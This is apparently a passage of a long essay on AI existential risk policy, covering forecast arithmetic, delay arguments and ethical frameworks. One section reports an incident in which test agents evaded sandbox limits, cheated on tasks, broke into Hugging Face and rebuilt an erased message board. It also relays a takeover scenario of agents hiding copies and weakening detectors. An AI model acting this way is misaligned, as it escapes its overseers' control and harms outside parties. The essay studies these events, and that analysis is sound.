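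Company staff may be less sceptical because they have a stake in the technology or because they see unpublished results. It is hard to tell which, as an episode in November 2026 shows. According to Mother Jones, four researchers from METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and has warned that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

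## Whether a distant threat can be left for later

People who expect dangerous AI to be decades away often conclude that work on it can wait. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni both reasoned roughly like this a decade ago. A late date does not justify waiting by itself, as the asteroid due in fifty years shows. The conclusion depends on four premises, which people seldom state together:

1. AI that could cause an existential catastrophe is decades away.
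2. Nothing that arrives earlier is existentially dangerous.
3. People can build safeguards once the danger is near.
4. Attention to the danger now comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

The first three premises make waiting seem low-risk, and the last makes acting now seem burdensome. If people could reliably build safeguards at short notice, it would hardly matter when the threat arrived, because they could start once they saw it coming. If they can't, anyone who wants to wait has to be very sure that the threat is far off and that weaker systems are harmless.

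### How sure anyone can be of a late date

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a late date based on how other technologies spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even a popular tool can be used for little of people's work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

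This is good evidence that AI will change hospitals and factories slowly, but weaker evidence about when a dangerous system will exist, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes much of their argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

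The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a bolder claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that simply enlarging language models will not produce it. Not knowing how to build it is some reason to expect that it will take a long time, but a poor reason to be certain that it will.

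Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe the median outcome, but that they can't be certain of it and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. A decision to wait depends on the early end of the range of forecasts as much as on the middle. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which puts the chance by 2033 somewhere between the two. Individual views vary far more, from researchers who say AGI already exists to others who think it is impossible.

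Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such forecasts because forecasters often define their milestones narrowly. One Metaculus question defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching parity by 2040, but that is little evidence of whether AI could replace a lawyer. This criticism does not apply to forecasts of HLMI, which covers every task.

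### A ten-year calculation

A rough calculation shows how much risk a late median can leave in the near future. Let p be the chance that HLMI arrives within ten years, and q the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe if it does arrive in that time. The chance of both is

$$p \times q$$

If p is 20% and q is 5%, the result is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. Both inputs are assumptions, so the table shows results for a range of values.

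| Chance of HLMI within ten years (p) | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. Someone who gives HLMI only a one in twenty chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks it would very probably turn out well, would still put the risk at 1 in 2,000. How much a society should spend to reduce a risk of that size is both a moral and a practical question.

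The table gives the size of the risk, but the value of starting now also depends on r, the share of that risk that people can remove only if they start now. The value of an early start is then p × q × r. With p at 20%, q at 5% and r at 10%, starting now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Someone who favors waiting can accept every number in the table and still argue that r is close to zero, because the same work on safeguards would be just as effective later.

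It is tempting to take p and q from the AI Impacts surveys, but multiplying the survey figures is only illustrative. One reason is arithmetical. Consider three invented researchers:

| | HLMI within ten years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.5%, but the median of the three researchers' own products is 3%. The correct method is to multiply each person's two answers and then summarise the products. Analysts could do this for everyone who answered both questions in AI Impacts' anonymised 2023 data.

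That would still leave a second problem, which is that AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of HLMI whenever it arrives, while q is about HLMI that arrives within ten years. Early arrival would leave less time for safety research, so a respondent might reasonably think it more likely to go wrong. The survey question also sets no deadline for the bad outcome, so the product would include catastrophes that happen long after the ten years end.

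### What the Hugging Face intrusion showed about control

The calculation leaves out anything that AI weaker than HLMI might do. People who think weaker systems pose no existential threat can cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested the related assumption that developers can keep such systems under control.

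OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and reduced their safeguards for the test. The AI agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

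Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn about the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained those answers. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

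Human mistakes contributed to the failure to control the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team's repairs after an outage happened to erase the agents' message board, which the people leading the response didn't know about. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

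OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented much of this, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates, made in hindsight. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

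The independent inquiry also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused mostly on a single week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

The incident shows that many agents can together evade restrictions, pursue a goal nobody gave them, and return after a partial repair, but not that they could end humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither report describes an attempt to gain lasting power over people. Agents interfered with one another's work, and some declined to take part. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's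 security team stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI could shut down the tests. An existential catastrophe would require AI to keep working against people trying to stop it and to have a means of killing or permanently subduing them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more worried. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the known cheating of six months earlier. She imagines agents secretly running copies of themselves inside an AI company, weakening the systems meant to detect them and recruiting later models. In her scenario, the company gives the agents more of its work until they control how it builds AI. Governments and armies may by then depend on the same AI systems. Cotra expects the most capable agents to be able to begin this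 process within about six months.

Cotra's percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring how close a takeover is. The later steps in her story are also much harder than the first, because a whole company would have to overlook the agents for a long time while delegating its work to them. She is more persuasive about detection. The agents in July made little effort to hide from human investigators, and she fears that later ones will hide better, so the next warning may be harder to see.

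In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blames negligence when AI programs misbehave. He explains that a language model is trained to produce plausible text, and a plausible plan may not be an acceptable one. A program that carries out such plans for days without supervision will eventually do something its owners did not want. He compares running a program this way to strapping a strimmer to a dog. He thinks the fault lies in one kind of system and not in AI generally, because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has no such trouble. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

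Newport may well be right about the cause, but that does not make the danger small. People can lose control of an unpredictable machine that has no agenda of its own, and carelessness makes this more likely. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Newport wants outside intervention now, so his position gives little support for waiting.

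The systems of July 2026 therefore weaken the second premise without disproving it. The damage stayed small after the controls failed because these systems had limited abilities and narrow aims, and more capable systems may not have the same limits.

### Whether safeguards can come later

The best argument for building safeguards later is that people regulate badly what they do not yet understand. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, which scholars call Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

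Narayanan and Kapoor write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They expect that people will be better able to prepare for very advanced AI once its predecessors exist. Regulators have sometimes responded well after a problem occurred. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic pauses in trading.

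The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, concludes from their work that safety laws written now to prevent catastrophe from AGI would address the wrong problems. The European Union has already faced a milder version of this problem. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified systems mainly by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

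Stuart Russell's best-known argument against waiting is a thought experiment from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Time's *Stuart Russell* retells. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will answer when it returns. The reply is absurd because nobody would treat 30 years' notice as a reason to do nothing.

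The story leaves out most of what makes the real decision hard. The aliens announce that they are coming, while experts disagree about whether superintelligence will ever exist. The email doesn't describe the aliens, so humanity would hardly know what to prepare, which is Collingridge's point. But humanity can decide whether and how to build advanced AI, whereas it can't cancel the aliens' visit. This gives people more reason to respond early, because some options may disappear as companies invest more and customers come to depend on the technology.

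International agreement on a new threat can take a decade or more. Chemists warned in 1974 that some industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit those gases in 1987. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, came in 1967, ten years after the first satellite. No one had yet stationed such a weapon there, so the treaty is also a counterexample to the claim that rules written early must address the wrong problem.

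These gaps include years when governments were hardly trying, so a treaty can take less time, especially when governments are frightened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, when scientists from both sides met to study how to detect explosions, and the 1963 agreement drew on that earlier work.

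Waiting is safe only if the time between a clear warning and the danger is longer than the time people need to respond. Forecasts are a poor guide to how much warning there will be. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. A government that planned to begin work 20 years before HLMI would have thought in 2022 that it could wait 18 years, and in 2023 that it could wait only four. Clear signals are not enough either. OpenAI had evidence of trouble in late May but did not prevent an attack in July, even though it had to persuade only its own staff, while an international response would require persuading 190 governments.

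Some preparation is useful whichever form AI takes. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would still make sense for a very different system, whereas a law that sets a technical limit for one type of model may be obsolete in a few years. LawAI, a legal research organisation, favours preserving governments' options. It assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that governments will need to oversee it in some way. *Radical Optionality*, which makes a similar case, acknowledges that uncertainty makes delay tempting but warns that "delay carries its own risks". Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

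Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they propose ways to do this without restricting which models companies may release, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for them. Ohm points out that their objection is to aggressive safety laws, such as the 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed. So even the most careful defenders of a late date want some work to begin now, though they disagree with people like Russell and Cotra about which work.

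Resilience cannot help people recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that stronger defences make an accident or attack less likely to cause it. The AI Futures Project doubts this for very advanced systems, arguing that people cannot make them safe through control alone and will also need to give them the right goals. If it is right, much of the necessary work is research, and nobody can predict how long that will take, which favours starting early.

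### Whether concern about extinction harms present victims

The last premise concerns the harm that attention to a distant threat may do now. Journalists, ministers and funders have limited time and money, and existential risk may draw their attention away from people already harmed by AI, such as job applicants wrongly rejected by biased software. Discussion of future AI may also help the companies that sell it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes the complaint that such discussion lends credence to irresponsible marketing, and notes that ethicists raised a similar complaint about nanotechnology in the 2000s. He adds that some scholars may overcompensate by making apocalyptic forecasts to avoid being mistaken for the industry's allies.

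The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this premise in three online experiments with participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes gives the sample as 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, the first group should have become less concerned about present harms.

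According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reading about existential threats increased people's fear of them, but participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses. Hoes, who worked on the study, called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" in a post, which makes it less likely that she designed the study to vindicate people who fear extinction.

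The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of danger. However, participants read only a few headlines, far less than months of news coverage, and they were members of the public, not ministers or heads of foundations. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, which has no fixed total, unlike a budget or a parliamentary timetable. If a committee spends an hour on superintelligence, it has less time for discrimination, however much its members care about both.

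These experiments therefore cannot show whether warnings about extinction have diverted money or policymakers' time from present harms. Researchers could compare grants, hearings and new laws on present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to estimate what would have happened without the warnings, because a donor who funds extinction research may never have intended to fund work on discrimination. New donors can increase total funding without reducing what is spent on present harms, but a government department with a fixed staff has to divide its time between the two.

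People who worry about extinction may gain from talking more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction holds the public's attention less well than these harms do. The finding also gives campaigners a reason to stress whichever harms raise the most concern, which may not be the ones they care about most.

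Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or", and some measures address both present and future harms. Hugging Face has already been the victim of an AI system that its developer failed to control. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above a certain capability use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such rules protect companies from break-ins now and would also help against more dangerous systems later. Ohm lists other proposals by Narayanan and Kapoor that could do the same, including more research on AI risks and early warning systems. He would go further and tackle the concentration of power in a few technology companies, which he sees as the root of both present harm and any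 runaway harm from AGI.

Stricter isolation of test systems does nothing for a job applicant rejected by biased software, and some rules would help one group at another's expense. Governments might restrict powerful open models, which anyone can download and run, to keep them from terrorists, but defenders use them too. Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct the attack on its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that every defender should have broad access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic rules designed for superintelligence would make its ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

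## Moral principles for acting on an uncertain chance of extinction

Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and disagree about what to do. One may be thinking of the generations who would never be born, and the other of a sick parent whom faster medical progress might save. Philosophers and economists offer four main grounds for acting on such a risk: the value of the whole human future, the costs and benefits to people now alive, precaution against catastrophe, and the wrong of endangering people without their consent.

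### The value of future generations

The first argument has three premises: future people matter as much as present people, there could be an enormous number of them, and people today can make it more likely that they will exist. If the best choice is the one with the highest expected value, even a small cut in the risk of extinction does more good than almost anything else.

Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people will live on it. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives in expectation.

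*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares work to reduce the risk of extinction with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. A billion dollars spent on nets therefore saves about 250,000 people. In the paper's smallest future, humanity stays on Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and produces another 10¹⁴ lives. Even then, spending the billion dollars on reducing extinction risk would do more good than the nets if it lowered that risk by more than one in 400 million. The paper's largest future, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, contains 10⁴⁵ lives.

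Numbers that large can outweigh every other consideration. Someone who accepts the 10⁴⁵ figure, and sees a one in 10²⁰ chance that an eccentric scheme would secure that future, should prefer the scheme to saving all eight billion people now alive. Most people take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

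Defenders can reply that ignoring small probabilities also creates problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that anyone who refuses all such gambles must either turn down enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. More practically, defenders can reply that the chances in the AI debate are not tiny. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and a government could plausibly change that by much more than one in 400 million. The objection is stronger against the claim that the far future should decide everything than against the claim that this risk deserves attention.

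The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing the risk is worth so much, even for people who accept the moral premises. His 2023 article *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from a simple model. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which comes to only nine centuries' worth when r is 10%. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone, they gain

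$$\Delta V = f \times v$$

The result does not depend on the level of risk, r, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent now but also shortens the future they are protecting, and the two effects cancel. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

The usual reply, which Ord favours, is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk r falls to a much lower level s after this century, the gain becomes f × v × r/s, which is 100 times larger when r is 10% and s is 0.1%. Thorstad asks what evidence there is that the risk will fall so far and stay there. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could protect people from other dangers. This is one way the risk could fall and stay low, but nobody can yet show that it will. Longtermists who expect high risk for many centuries therefore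 have less reason to make preventing extinction their overriding priority than those who expect the danger to pass.

### Costs and benefits for people now alive

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this dispute. Governments already pay for safer roads and cleaner air when the lives saved are worth more than the cost, valuing those lives by what citizens would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If catastrophes from AI and other causes threaten people now alive, governments should reduce those risks for the same reason, provided they can do it cheaply enough.

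Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate the risk to Americans from a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

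They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume the measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners or future generations.

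The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The figure is therefore a judgment, not a measurement, and it covers all three dangers together. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But on the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000, so rejecting it on grounds of cost requires believing that the research would achieve practically nothing.

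They also think governments cannot act on the longtermist argument, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation, and voters would not accept that. They argue that governments should fund such refuges only as far as living people are willing to pay for them.

Their calculation is about spending money on safety. It does not settle whether to build the dangerous technology, because forgoing advanced AI also means giving up any benefits it would have brought.

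### Growth against survival in Jones's model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the two directly. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI raises growth to a rate g of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it until consumption per person reaches the level c* at which

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

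Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar.

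If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and people should use the AI until v, the value of life, rises from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. Since v is already higher than that, they should never use the AI.

How long v(c) takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. At 10% growth, that takes four and a half years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about 4%. With γ at 1, people would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction.

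In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes when people first use the AI. The last three columns below give the highest one-off risk worth taking, compared with never using the AI.

| γ | Total risk accepted when δ is 1% | One-off risk, 10% growth | One-off risk, infinite consumption | One-off risk, 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-off risks) | 33% | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
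| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the risk of extinction a person would accept, because the wellbeing gained from consumption has an upper limit, while the wellbeing gained from a longer life does not. If AI also cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a person with a γ of 2 would accept a 29% risk instead of 4.9%. Whether AI can cure diseases therefore affects the acceptable risk much more than whether it makes people rich.

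In Jones's model, concern for the future supports caution only if AI brings no large gain in lifespan, which is awkward for longtermists. Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption. If AI does nothing for health, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, as longtermists would expect. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would also live longer and more people would be alive at any time.

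Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and uses the model to see which assumptions matter. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model, and Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

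### The lives lost while AI waits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Others have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

The first calculation considers only people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone lengthens the average life if

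$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Neither number is a recommendation, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, and later versions of the model allow for that reluctance.

How long to wait before launching an AI system depends on how fast research makes it safer. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by half a percentage point. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is about seven months.

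Those short waits depend partly on a simplification. A constant 1 in 40 chance of death gives the right average lifespan but means that 2.5% of people die every year. The 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore counts about three times too many deaths during a short delay. With the actual death rate, and research that halves the risk each year, the best wait is a little over two years.

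Bostrom also considers a pause between building the system and releasing it, when developers can study the system itself. In the version where such a system exists today, the best pause at a 5% risk is 3.6 months. Bostrom assumes the fastest period of safety research will last exactly that long, so the result largely reflects that assumption.

Delay harms some people more than others. Old, sick and very poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and healthy people are better able to wait. A pause can also go wrong, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes, or by letting computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

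Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more limited, since the paper sets aside future generations and does not claim to support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered. But people would die during a pause of decades whatever moral view one takes, and those who advocate such a pause owe those people a justification.

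### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations require a probability, and estimates for AI range from zero to well above 25%. The precautionary argument, which does not require one, is that people should take reasonable precautions without waiting for proof when an activity could cause a catastrophe and scientists can neither rule it out nor say how likely it is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the classic objection to a strict precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. A country that bans a new drug because it might be dangerous also leaves patients with the disease. Similarly, a ban on advanced AI might prevent a disaster but might also leave humanity without AI's help against an engineered pandemic.

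Sunstein later defended a narrower rule in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). When people cannot assign probabilities and one outcome would be catastrophic, it can be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that this does not mean giving up too much. Economists call this maximin. Maximin works well when only one option could end in catastrophe, but it does not help people choose if they could also go extinct while they wait, because the worst outcome is then the same either way.

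The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better answer to the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he holds a precaution's possible harms to the same standard of evidence as the danger it is meant to prevent. If the evidence that would justify a ban on AI also suggests that enforcing the ban could start a nuclear war, the principle does not support the ban. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least burdensome. Six months of outside testing would pass easily, since nobody has described a plausible way it could lead to a catastrophe. Steel's version usually supports modest measures and offers less support for a permanent ban.

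### Risks imposed without consent

The last ground is that it is normally wrong to expose people to a grave risk of death without their agreement, even if the gamble is good for them on average. Eight billion people have not agreed to let AI companies risk their lives, so the companies have no right to do it. Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out consent, because a patient chooses the risk for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses it for everyone.

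Taken literally, requiring consent from everyone affected would rule out almost every activity, including driving a car, flying a plane over a town or opening a power station, because somebody nearby would always object. Refusing to build AI also affects people without their consent, including patients whom AI might have saved.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system that works to each person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, the same laws apply to all drivers, and insurers compensate the injured. Advanced AI does not yet meet this standard, because no one could compensate the victims of extinction and the companies that create the risk also collect much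 of the profit.

Another reason not to leave the choice to the builders is that they could be honest about the danger, face it fully themselves and still choose a level of risk that is too high for everyone else. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

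### Whether to train a system with a 5% chance of extinction

Suppose a company is ready to train a system that its own staff think has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. That amounts to 400 million expected deaths, as many as the world now has in six and a half years. Whether this is too many depends on the alternative. The company has to choose between training the system and giving it up, and if it can make the system safer, it also has to decide how long to wait.

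For people now alive, giving up the system is a close call in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and no gains in health, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%, so the company should refuse to train a system with a 5% risk. If the system would also halve the death rate, the company should train it. It is easier to judge whether to wait. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, even if the system would have ended all death. That equals about 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, so the company should wait if another year of research would reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, but train now if it would reduce the risk only to 4.5%.

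Someone who counts future generations should wait in both cases. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a one-year delay gives up almost none of that future. The main drawback is another year of exposure to other dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% a century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if the new system would remove that danger completely, the delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points. The exception is someone who shares Thorstad's view that risk will stay high for many centuries. She expects humanity's future to be much shorter, so the lives lost now count for more.

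Precaution also favours waiting, at least while testing and outside review can still make the system safer. The staff's 5% is a guess, and a developer should not treat it as a safe upper limit. The delay should cover training as well as release, because danger can begin before release, as it did at Hugging Face. Precaution becomes much less decisive if a more careless rival is about to train a similar system, since waiting could then end in extinction too.

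The objection from consent applies whatever probability of extinction the company estimates. Even at 1%, the company would be imposing 80 million expected deaths on people who had no say. A rival's recklessness might make training the lesser evil, but the company would still lack those people's consent. No company can ask eight billion people individually, so the nearest substitute is a decision by public authorities that answer to the people at risk, can see the evidence and have the power to refuse.

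## Published ethical codes and developers' safety policies

A public authority can refuse a dangerous AI system only after someone has defined what counts as dangerous and who must act. Scientists, international organisations and the Vatican have published ethical codes for AI, which mostly state values. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published safety policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These policies are much closer to rules, but each company writes and revises its own.

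### Five tests of a rigorous framework

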